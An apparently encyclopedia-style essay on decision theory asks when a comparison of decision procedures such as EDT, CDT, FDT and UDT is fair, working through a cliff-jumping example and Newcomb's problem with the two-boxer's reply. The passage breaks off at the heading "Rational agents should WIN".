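# Cliff-jumping and similar decision problems: when is a comparison of decision procedures fair?

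## What it means to call a decision problem unfair

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. Philosophers and computer scientists test rival theories on small imagined scenarios, and in some of these the followers of one theory reliably end up with less money than the followers of another. Often the whole difference comes from one act that the poorer agents will not perform, such as jumping off a cliff or leaving a box of money behind. Critics take the difference as a sign that those agents choose badly. Defenders answer that the scenario is unfair because its rules make agents of that kind lose, so their losses don't show how well they choose.

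The dispute developed around Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. In this problem, a closed box holds a million dollars only if someone predicted that the agent would leave behind a visible thousand dollars. The dispute has since spread to many related cases.

### The parts of a decision problem

A *decision problem*, or scenario, describes an agent's options and beliefs, and the rule that determines the payoffs. Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* present one as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each possible state of the world, and an outcome in each cell.

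An *act* is one thing the agent can do at the moment of choice. A *policy* is a plan that specifies an act for each possible observation. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the agent planned it. A *decision procedure* is a rule that takes a described situation and returns an act. A *predictor* forecasts the agent's choice, perhaps fallibly, and uses the forecast to fix part of the payoff before the agent chooses. A *refuser* is an agent whose procedure will not perform the act that the scenario rewards.

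One act *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world, provided that the choice of act does not affect which state holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this condition is needed with the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. The argument fails because studying changes his chance of passing.

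### Four theories

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a scenario in which the main decision theories disagree. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that her twin will choose as she does.

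**Evidential decision theory (EDT)**: choose the act that, once you learn you have performed it, gives the highest expected value. In symbols, the agent maximizes

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(a, s)$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of state $s$ given that she performs act $a$, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of the outcome. Cooperating scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Defecting scores 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So she cooperates.

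**Causal decision theory (CDT)**: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent maximizes

$$U(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid do(a))\, u(a, s)$$

where $do(a)$, a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that she imagines the act set from outside, lets everything causally downstream of it change, and holds the rest fixed. The twin's choice is not downstream of hers, so the probability that the twin cooperates is the same number $p$ on both rows. Cooperating scores $p$ × $1,000,000, and defecting scores exactly $1,000 more, for every value of $p$. So she defects, and since the twin reasons identically, both of them almost certainly leave with $1,000. (CDT has several other formulations, which agree with this one in ordinary cases.)

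The two formulas differ in whether they count correlation without causation. To illustrate the worry about counting it, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learned that she took the $1, you might infer that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

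Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. When she compares her options, she varies the procedure's output, and every copy or accurate forecast of the procedure varies with it. In the twins' case, she compares a world in which both cooperate with a world in which both defect, and she cooperates. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that FDT and CDT recommend the same choice if only one relevant instance of the procedure exists.

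Under FDT, an agent must reason about what would follow from something logically impossible, because a fixed procedure has only one possible output on a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out which other facts would change along with the output, and describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that while an agent under CDT considers what would happen if *she* chose A or B, under FDT she considers what would happen if the *right choice according to FDT* were A or B, which is a hypothesis about much more than her present choice.

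Under **updateless decision theory (UDT)**, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she made any observations. She scores each policy as a whole, using the probabilities she had at the start. A policy can assign different acts to different observations, so she still responds to what she sees, but she does not abandon the policy because an observation has made some other act look better. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes a short version from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), which is to do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". The boundary with FDT is blurry, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also selects policies.

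EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever everything correlated with the agent's act, apart from her own decision procedure, is an effect of the act. Most everyday decisions are like this. The theories can disagree only if something else is correlated with her act without being an effect of it: a twin's choice, a predictor's forecast, or a common cause of her act and how well she fares.

### The charge and the counter-charge

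Written out as an argument, the charge of unfairness goes roughly like this:

1. In this scenario, agents of kind K end up poorer than other agents.
2. They end up poorer because the rules respond to their being of kind K.
3. So their poverty is no evidence against K's decision procedure.

This argument is mostly made against Yudkowsky and Soares, but they give a clear case in which it works. A predictor could pay a fortune to exactly those agents who follow the rule "pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet". Nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a good guide to action. The predictor could have rewarded any other procedure in the same way, so the winnings are not evidence that the rule is a good one.

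Defenders of CDT have long said something similar about Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replied on behalf of agents who take both boxes. He said they never had any choice about the million, since there was no million to be had when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational.

The opposing argument takes its name from the taunt in Lewis's title. It can run in the same form:

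1. In this scenario, agents of kind K foreseeably end up poorer than other agents.
2. They end up poorer because the rules respond to an act that K's procedure rules out, and any agent who performs that act, or predictably would, gets the money, however she came to her decision.
3. So their poverty is evidence against K's decision procedure.

Both sides accept that the K agents are poorer, and they may also agree about who receives what. If every K agent refuses the act and every other agent performs it, a rule that pays for the act and a rule that pays for not being K pay the same people the same amounts. To tell the rules apart, we have to consider agents whose act doesn't match their kind, such as a K agent who performs the act by accident or another agent who refuses out of superstition. If the K agent would be paid for the accident (or, where a predictor does the paying, for an accident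 the predictor foresaw), the payoff depends on the act.

Even then, the final step in both arguments is disputable. A defender of CDT can grant that the money follows the act and still deny that the act was sensible. An opponent can reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that "this problem rewards irrationality" explains why a procedure already known to be bad succeeds, but begs the question when the procedure's rationality is in dispute. Lewis thought the matter was a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

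### Two questions to put to every case

*What does the payoff respond to?* Think of an employer with a bonus to give. There are four things she might pay for.

- The act performed: she pays after the worker has done the shift.
- The act predicted: she pays in advance whoever she expects to do the shift.
- The act predicted for another scenario: she pays for this job according to how she expects the applicant would behave in a quite different one.
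- The procedure itself: she pays applicants who follow EDT, say, and does not care what they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the line between fair and unfair just below predicted acts on this list. They grant that a scenario is unfair if it penalizes an agent for her procedure, or for sensible behaviour in some other problem. But they consider it fair to pay an agent for a predicted act, because they think agents choose what they do, even if they may not choose which procedure they run. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defence of FDT, sets a similar condition, that the predictor may simulate the agent's actions but may not use information about her decision theory.

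A commenter on that post would draw the line between fair and unfair problems differently, and argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem penalizes people for picking the most useful option in their situation. Since usefulness is a causal notion, on this view, that amounts to penalizing agents who choose by causal expected value. If that is right, a rule that mentions only acts can still single out a decision procedure, so the wording of the rule may not be enough to determine whether a problem is fair.

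*Did the agents being compared have the same options?* Two agents can have the same list of acts but be able to get very different sums. In the twins' case, an agent whose twin defects chooses between nothing and $1,000, while an agent whose twin cooperates chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. So the typical defector takes the larger of her two sums and the typical cooperator takes the smaller of hers, but the cooperator still gets $999,000 more.

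Chloe, a two-boxer in the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, makes this complaint. In an early draft, she objects that her opponent compares the riches of people with different opportunities. In the published version (Gallow 2021), she concludes that the mark of rational choice is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, which is not the same as the wealth the agent ends up with.

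But "option" can be read another way. Someone sympathetic to FDT would say that each agent in the twins' case faced the same two prospects, a million for cooperating and a thousand for defecting, because her twin's choice was never fixed independently of hers. *Newcomb University* describes the same disagreement about an imaginary follower of CDT called Causey, who keeps getting electric shocks. One defence is that nearly all the outcomes available to agents like Causey involve a shock, so he does nothing embarrassing in choosing an ordinary shock over a worse one. Opponents can answer by defining an available outcome differently. Which outcomes count as available depends on what one holds fixed while imagining a different choice, and the theories disagree about what to hold fixed.

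The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answer to the other. For example, a casino pays every gambler according to the bet she placed, but a gambler who arrived with ten times as much money as the others had better options.

### Judging an act, a policy or an agent

"She chose badly" can mean that another act would have been better, given the situation at that moment. It can also mean that her policy was not the best one to adopt before she saw anything, or that she is the wrong sort of agent and a person with a different procedure or disposition would do better in life. These verdicts can differ, and much of the argument about fairness is between people who are evaluating different things.

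The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a defender of CDT can use the distinction. A rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since a predictor who sees the disposition will fill the box. Taking one box may still be irrational when the time comes. The defender claims only that taking both boxes is *conditionally* rational, meaning that it is the better act given the circumstances, including any earlier failure to prepare. Causey's case has the same structure. One may criticize him for not becoming a different sort of person, or for staying in a hazardous job, without finding fault with what he does when he faces a hazard.

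Some writers explicitly evaluate acts separately from dispositions or commitments. William MacAskill's "Global CDT" applies the causal test separately to acts, dispositions and rules, and allows the answers to differ. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT and UDT as theories of what it would be good to have committed to, and leaves the question of which act is rational to ordinary decision theory.

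Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. They add that followers of CDT would, given the chance, modify themselves to stop using it in future problems, and they think this disqualifies CDT as the correct account of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, agree that CDT agents would do this but don't consider it a defect. The disagreement is over whether a useful disposition makes the act it produces rational. By the time the agent acts, the predictor has already responded to the disposition, and "it was good to be someone who would do this" implies "it is good to do this now" only with a further premise.

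How to measure performance also depends on what is being evaluated. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors regularly claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes imagining an intervention, by education or by law, that makes a whole population follow a given theory, and comparing theories by how the population then fares. Yudkowsky and Soares score an agent by the utility she would get on average if she faced the same problem repeatedly. Both methods evaluate a procedure and the people who follow it, so a defender of CDT could accept all the results and still deny that they evaluate a single act.

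## The cliff: one jump rewarded in four ways

Suppose an agent who cares only about money stands at the edge of a cliff and can jump or walk away. If she jumps, she will certainly survive, but her injuries will cost her $10,000. There is a prize of $1,000,000, and the four versions of the example differ only in how someone decides who gets it.

- Version A, payment on landing: a sponsor pays the agent the prize once she has jumped. If she walks away, she gets nothing.
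- Version B, the closed account: yesterday a predictor forecast whether she would jump. If he expected a jump, he paid the prize into an account in her name, and otherwise he left the account empty. She learns the balance only after choosing, and she keeps it whatever she does.
- Version C, the open account: this works like version B, except that she sees the balance before she chooses. The predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a full account, and he paid in the prize if he expected her to jump.
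- Version D, the named theory: a sponsor pays the prize to every follower of one particular decision theory, such as FDT, and ignores what they do on the cliff.

The predictor is right about 99% of the agents who would jump and 99% of the agents who would not, and the agent knows this. Version B is Newcomb's problem with an injury in place of the thousand dollars that a one-boxer gives up. Version C corresponds to a variant in which both boxes are transparent.

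| Version | Whose followers jump | Average for jumpers | Average for refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, payment on landing | CDT, EDT, FDT, UDT | $990,000 | $0 |
| B, closed account | EDT, FDT, UDT | $980,000 | $10,000 |
| C, open account | FDT, UDT (if the account is full) | $980,100 | $10,000 |
| D, named theory | None | No jumpers | $1,000,000 for followers of the named theory, $0 for others |

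### Working out who jumps

In version A, the jump causes the payment, so jumping is worth $990,000 and walking away is worth nothing. Every decision theory therefore recommends jumping.

In version B, an agent following CDT reasons as she did in the twins' case. However likely she thinks the account is to be full, jumping doesn't make it more likely, so she walks away because that leaves her $10,000 better off. For an agent following EDT, the account is 99% likely to be full if she jumps and 1% likely if she walks away. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000 for jumping and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 for walking away, so she jumps.

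These expected values are also the average outcomes. Of a hundred people who jump, 99 find a full account and gain $990,000 each, while one is injured and gains nothing. If a hundred people refuse, 99 get nothing and one finds a million dollars.

An agent following FDT also jumps in version B, provided that the predictor made his forecast by modelling her reasoning. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critique of FDT, points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem might instead base the forecast on a trait that merely correlates with the choice, such as whether the agent had a professor who took both boxes. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, because a different output from the agent's procedure would not have changed the forecast. If the predictor at the cliff based his forecast on whether the agent's mother was a diver, FDT would give her no reason to jump, though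 EDT still might. From here on, we assume that he models her reasoning.

Version C separates EDT from FDT. Once the agent has seen that her account is full, her act gives her no further evidence about the balance. She ends up with $990,000 if she jumps and $1,000,000 if she walks away, so followers of EDT now walk away, as followers of CDT do. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an essay sympathetic to FDT, likewise observes that followers of EDT take both of the transparent boxes.

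An agent following UDT has four policies to compare:

- Jump only if the account is full: 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100.
- Jump whatever the balance: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000.
- Never jump: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.
- Jump only if the account is empty: 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $10,000 = $100.

So she jumps if the account is full and walks away if it is empty. This policy averages $100 more than jumping does in version B, because one jumper in a hundred sees an empty account and avoids an injury equivalent to losing $10,000. FDT gives the same advice, at least in the form that selects policies. This reasoning is odd because the agent, while looking at the balance, evaluates her choice as if it could still affect whether the account is full.

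The best policy and its average payoff depend on exactly what the predictor forecasts. In the version of the transparent boxes in *An Opinionated Introduction*, the predictor supplies the million only if he expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars behind no matter what she sees. If the predictor at the cliff followed that rule, the best policy would be to jump even when she can see that the account is empty, and the average would fall back to $980,000.

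In version D nobody has a reason to jump. Suppose the sponsor has named FDT. A follower of FDT gets $1,000,000 if she walks away and $990,000 if she jumps. Anyone else gets nothing if she walks away and loses $10,000 if she jumps.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor doesn't need to be anywhere near 99% accurate for jumpers to come out ahead. Let $p$ be his accuracy, the same for jumpers and refusers. In version B, jumpers do better on average when

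$$1{,}000{,}000\,p - 10{,}000 > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p > 0.505$. In version C, jumpers pay for the injury only when they have seen a full account, so the condition is

$$990{,}000\,p > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p > 1{,}000{,}000 / 1{,}990{,}000$, or about 50.25%.

For a prize $M$ and a cost $c$, the threshold in version B is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2M}$. The same formula gives 50.05% for the psychological twins, where cooperating costs $1,000 and the twin's cooperation is worth $1 million. *An Opinionated Introduction* concludes from the twins' case that the correlation barely has to be better than chance. It expects that much correlation between any two people, and infers that problems of this kind are common in ordinary life. That expectation is a guess about human psychology, not backed by measurements. A slight correlation also gives only a slight advantage,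 so at 51% accuracy, jumpers in version B average $500,000 and refusers $490,000.

The phrase "right 99% of the time" can also mislead. Suppose 99 out of every 100 people who come to the cliff jump, and the predictor forecasts a jump for everyone. He is right 99% of the time, but every account is full, so the refusers leave with $1,000,000 and the jumpers with $990,000. Whether jumpers do better on average depends on how much more often they have a full account than refusers do. In version B, the difference must be more than one percentage point.

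These thresholds show who ends up richer, but only some agents would act on them. In version B, an EDT follower jumps if the accuracy is above 50.5% and walks away if it is below, while a CDT follower walks away at any accuracy.

### What the refuser can complain about

Imagine a refuser who says, in each version, that the rules are rigged against people like her.

This objection fails in version A. The sponsor pays anyone who lands in the water, including someone who slipped. The refuser could have jumped and would have been $990,000 richer if she had, so even CDT recommends jumping.

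In version D she is clearly right if the sponsor has named a theory she doesn't follow. Nothing she does on the cliff will get her the prize, however good her reasons. A commenter on the *Decision Theory FAQ* describes a nearly identical case where the predictor gives $1,000 to everyone who subscribes to theory A and nothing to anyone else. As with the prize for choosing alphabetically, the winnings don't show which theory is best.

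Version B is harder. A familiar form of the complaint appears in Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where an imaginary two-boxer says it isn't his fault that the predictor rewards only irrational dispositions, and adds that "it's already too late for me to do anything about that". These two claims need different answers.

The claim that the predictor rewards irrationality wrongly puts version B close to version D, because the predictor at the cliff doesn't consider whether a jump would be rational. An agent who has no interest in expected value and jumps off every cliff she comes to averages $980,000 in version B, but in version D she loses $10,000 unless the sponsor happens to have named her rule.

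A commenter on Chappell's post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* considers a similar agent, whose decision theory is "always jump off the nearest cliff". The commenter grants that this theory will win in narrow circumstances, but says it won't win on average. That seems right, and it limits what the cliff can show about anyone's procedure. The compulsive jumper does as well as a follower of FDT in version B, but she also injures herself at every cliff where nobody is offering a prize. She wins in version B because the money depends on the forecast act, so her winnings don't show that her rule is a good one.

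We have to assume that the predictor treats every way of reaching a choice alike. Suppose an agent lets a fair coin decide whether she jumps. If the predictor foresees the toss as well as he foresees everything else, she averages $495,000, halfway between the jumpers and the refusers. If he instead leaves the account empty for anyone he expects to toss a coin, she loses $5,000 on average, ignoring his errors, and an agent who jumps because of a coin gets less than one who jumps after thinking it over. Another commenter on Chappell's post says that any useful scenario of this type has to specify how the predictor handles randomness, and suggests either paying nothing or paying in proportion to the probabilities. On the cliff, paying in proportion would again give the coin-tosser $495,000. Paying nothing would make her payoff depend partly on how she decides, which is the feature that makes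 version D unfair.

In a *decision-determined problem*, the payoffs depend only on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on how she reaches the choice. Versions A, B and C are decision-determined if the predictor has no special rule for coins, but Version D is not.

The two-boxer's other claim, that it's too late, is true of the refuser in version B, because nothing she does once she is on the cliff will change the balance. The central dispute about Newcomb's problem is over what follows from that. *An Opinionated Introduction* gives the usual reply, that a choice that predictably leads to punishment wasn't rational to begin with. But "leads to" can mean "causes" or "is a reliable sign of". Walking away is a reliable sign of an empty account but does not cause one, so a follower of CDT can reject the reply.

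In version C the refuser has a stronger case for walking away, since she can see that she would gain nothing from the injury. In the equivalent case with transparent boxes, Schwarz thinks taking both is the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000, though he agrees that almost everyone who takes only one ends up with a million dollars.

Some critics of FDT treat cases like version C as no better than version D. The commenter on the *Decision Theory FAQ* compares the transparent boxes to the $1,000 for subscribers to theory A. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* discusses a case in which followers of FDT accept a serious bodily injury and do better on average. It compares their success to that of people who follow CDT or EDT when a demon pays a billion dollars to anyone who follows either theory. The comparison with version D overlooks a difference in the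 rules. A follower of CDT who would jump on seeing a full account, perhaps because she can never resist a dare, will probably find the account full in version C. If the sponsor in version D has named FDT, she gets nothing. The critics could accept this and still call jumping in front of a full account irrational, but they would need an argument about the act itself, which the analogy with version D doesn't supply.

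### "I was denied the option" and "I would not take it"

A refuser might explain being poor in two ways. She might say "I was denied the option", meaning that no act open to her would have brought her the money, or "I would not take it", meaning that some act would have and she declined to perform it. Only the second explanation is true in version A, and only the first is true in version D for anyone who doesn't follow the named theory.

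In version B each can be true, depending on what we mean by an option. The refuser had the same options as everyone else if options are acts, since nobody stopped her from jumping, but she almost certainly had worse ones if options are sums of money. If her account was empty, she could either refuse and get nothing, or jump, be injured and lose $10,000. This is the sense in which Lewis said that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The critic replies that the account was empty only because the predictor expected her to refuse, and that if she had been going to jump, he would almost certainly have foreseen it. As with the twins, the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice.

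Seeing the balance changes the complaint in version C. Out of a hundred refusers, one sees a full account, walks away with $1,000,000, and has nothing to complain about. She does $10,000 better than a jumper who sees the same balance. The other 99 see an empty account and walk away, as any sensible jumper would. They have turned nothing down. "I would not take it" is true of them only as a claim about what they would have done if they had seen a full account.

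This gives them an argument that refusers in version B don't have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a scenario is unfair if it penalizes an agent for sensible behaviour in some other problem, and these 99 can say that the full account was another problem for them. A defender of UDT would answer that this was the same problem with a different observation, and that a policy for the problem has to cover both balances. Whether version C meets Yudkowsky and Soares's standard therefore depends on whether the two balances belong to one problem or two.

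It also matters when the refuser learned about the scheme. Suppose that, before the predictor made his forecast for version B, someone had offered to bind her to jump, in a way the predictor could see. Accepting would have raised her expected winnings from $10,000 to $980,000. Since the binding would have affected the forecast, a follower of CDT would have paid up to $970,000 for it. A refuser who turned down that offer could hardly say that she was denied the option, though one who first heard of the predictor at the edge of the cliff would have a better claim to say so.

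## Newcomb's problem: do one-boxers choose better or get better options?

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). It has the same structure as the closed account on the cliff, except that the loss is a thousand dollars left behind rather than an injury.

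An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (*one-box*) or take both (*two-box*). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
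| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out, both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, and he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. He only asked the reader to have "enormous confidence" in the forecasts. Later writers usually pick a number. Suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and that the agent knows this. One-boxers then average

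$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = \$990{,}000$$

and two-boxers average

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = \$11{,}000.$$

The argument for two-boxing uses the same table but doesn't use the 99% figure. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Nothing the agent does now will change what the predictor left, so two-boxing dominates. Defenders often add a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to be rich. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that she takes both.

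Dominance depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table, with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Dominance reasoning goes wrong if the agent's act influences which column she is in, as with the student who decides not to study. But Nozick saw that expected-value reasoning can also go wrong, if the act is correlated with the column but doesn't influence it. In his example, Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who didn't. Stu's disease is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that he is Tom's son and will stay healthy. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since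 Joe can't change who his father is. Two-boxers think that leaving the thousand behind is the same mistake. Followers of FDT deny the parallel because the predictor models the agent's reasoning, whereas a gene doesn't model Joe's.

People have never agreed about the answer. Nozick put the problem to many friends and students and found that they split almost evenly, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) reports that readers who wrote in after Martin Gardner's 1973 *Scientific American* column on the problem favoured one box by 5 to 2, and that Newcomb himself was a one-boxer. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

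### How the charge of unfairness arose

Two-boxers have to explain why they can expect to end up with a thousand dollars while one-boxers, whom they consider irrational, end up with a million. Most later two-boxers have repeated the answer that Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave in a 1978 paper, which Lewis quotes: if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded".

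Lewis agreed, but preferred to say that irrationality is richly *pre-rewarded*, because the predictor pays before anyone has chosen, and "rewarded" wrongly suggests that the irrational act causes the payment. He then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. It seems that everyone could accept it, since a good enough predictor could surely make the irrational rich and the rational poor, whatever rationality turns out to be.

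Lewis tried to prove this by turning the problem around, and found that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns, whichever choice that is. Let $m_1$ be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and $m_2$ her probability that it is there if she takes both. There are three possibilities:

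- If $m_1 < m_2 + 0.001$, EDT condemns one-boxing. The predictor therefore pays one-boxers, so $m_1$ is close to 1 and $m_2$ is close to 0, which contradicts the inequality.
- If $m_1 > m_2 + 0.001$, EDT condemns two-boxing. The predictor therefore pays two-boxers, so $m_1$ is close to 0 and $m_2$ is close to 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If $m_1 = m_2 + 0.001$, EDT condemns neither, so the predictor never pays. Then both probabilities are close to 0, and on Lewis's reckoning they can't differ by the required 0.001.

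So no such predictor is possible, because once an agent believes that the predictor pays well for a choice, EDT recommends that choice. Some people who heard the argument suggested that an agent might be sure she will do the rational thing, conclude that there is almost certainly no million for her, and take both boxes to get her thousand. Lewis answered that an agent who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do. If she were certain that she would two-box, she would give one-boxing probability zero, and EDT would have no conditional probability with which to evaluate it.

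This is why Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently say that the predictor rewards irrationality in advance, but that claim is part of their theory, and one-boxers can consistently deny it. The two positions aren't quite symmetrical, however, because a follower of CDT knows before she chooses that her choice is associated with being poor. According to Lewis, a predictor could tie an EDT follower's choice to being poor only by surprising her.

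James Joyce gave the two-boxer's answer as a conversation in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), which Yudkowsky quotes at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The predictor is a psychologist. Irene refuses the thousand dollars and is rich, while Rachel takes the thousand and has nothing else. Rachel explains that she isn't rich because she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expected to refuse the money. She knew that about herself, so she reasonably believed that her account was empty and that a thousand dollars was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce says Rachel can admit that she does, because she is wishing for "Irene's options", which doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

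### The two-boxer's reply, step by step

Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce all give roughly this reply:

1. The predictor filled or did not fill each agent's box before she chose, and her choice had no effect on what he did.
2. So Irene almost certainly had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and Rachel almost certainly had a choice between nothing and $1,000.
3. What an agent wins counts for or against her choice only when we compare it with what she herself would have won by choosing differently.
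4. Rachel would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken one box, and Irene would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both.
5. So Rachel chose well and Irene chose badly, even though Irene is richer.

With the 99% predictor, each group's boxes lead to these averages:

| | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that one-boxers face (99% are full) | $990,000 | $991,000 |
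| Boxes that two-boxers face (1% are full) | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The taunt compares the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row. The two-boxer accepts both figures, but she thinks only comparisons within a row measure how well someone chose. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe makes the same proposal when she asks how her opponent would have done with the series of boxes Chloe expects to face.

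**Whether the choice has no effect on the box.** Hardly anyone disputes this as part of the story, but the agent has to believe it too. Schmidtz and Wright say that they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence, and only the opaque one if they couldn't rule influence out. Very little doubt is enough. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that her choice somehow does influence the forecast, so that one-boxing would give her a 99% chance of the million and two-boxing a 1% chance. In that case one-boxing is better by $979,000, and otherwise it is worse by $1,000. CDT then recommends one-boxing if

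$$979{,}000\,q > 1{,}000\,(1 - q)$$

which is to say if $q$ is more than about 0.1%. Someone who one-boxes because she half suspects a trick may therefore be following CDT. This makes it hard to read a theory of rationality into the letters to Gardner, since we don't know how many of his readers fully accepted the set-up.

**What each agent would have won.** An opponent could say that if Rachel had taken one box, the psychologist would have foreseen it and her account would have been full. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that people do sometimes reason backwards in this way. We might say of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. The paper doubts that ordinary English works as Gibbard and Harper claim, but lets them stipulate their meaning, which makes step 4 true.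 The stipulation can't show that this is the kind of "if" a person should use when she makes a decision. Lewis himself noticed that each side relies on a different conditional. One-boxers are moved by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire" and two-boxers by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand", and both can be true of the same agent.

The argument depends on the claim that each agent competes only with herself, and the best support for this claim comes from cases where comparing different people is plainly wrong. Wells describes one such case, called Bluecomb, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much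 richer, yet he gives up $1,000 every time, while Green could not have done better than he did. If blue-eyed people happened to favour one-boxing, one-boxers would be richer on average, but that would be no reason to take one box.

Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor uses a brain scan and expects one-boxing from anyone with a certain neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Then, Wells says, the best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is that people with E often get the chance to win a million dollars and people without it seldom do. This explanation doesn't depend on how rationally they chose.

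The analogy shows that an act can be correlated with wealth without deserving credit for it. But eye colour differs from E in two ways that a one-boxer will care about. First, the agent in Bluecomb knows the colour of her eyes, so taking one box tells her nothing new about the money, and Wells notes that EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has E, and her choice is strong evidence about it. Second, eye colour has nothing to do with how a person makes decisions. Becoming convinced last year that one-boxing is right would not have changed Green's eyes, but it would probably have changed the result of a two-boxer's scan, since the predictor can be reliable only if E is tied to whatever makes people one-box. A two-boxer can correctly answer that E is now as fixed as anyone's eyes, but she is then relying on causal control to decide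 which differences between people matter, and an opponent of CDT doesn't accept that standard.

Comparing an agent only with herself can also give strange verdicts in other problems. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica reminds Chloe of a game with a black door and a white door, where the predictor puts $100 behind whichever door he expects the player *not* to choose. He is right 80% of the time. Players who pick black average $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking white with the money where it was. The reverse holds for players who pick white. By the standard in step 3, both choices are bad, so Chloe has to look for a more complicated rule. A two-boxer who only wants to defend two-boxing can avoid this difficulty by restricting the comparison to cases like Newcomb's problem, where taking both comes out $1,000 ahead whichever row of boxes one uses. That defends one act but does not yet explain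 in general how riches and rationality are connected.

### "Rational agents should WIN"

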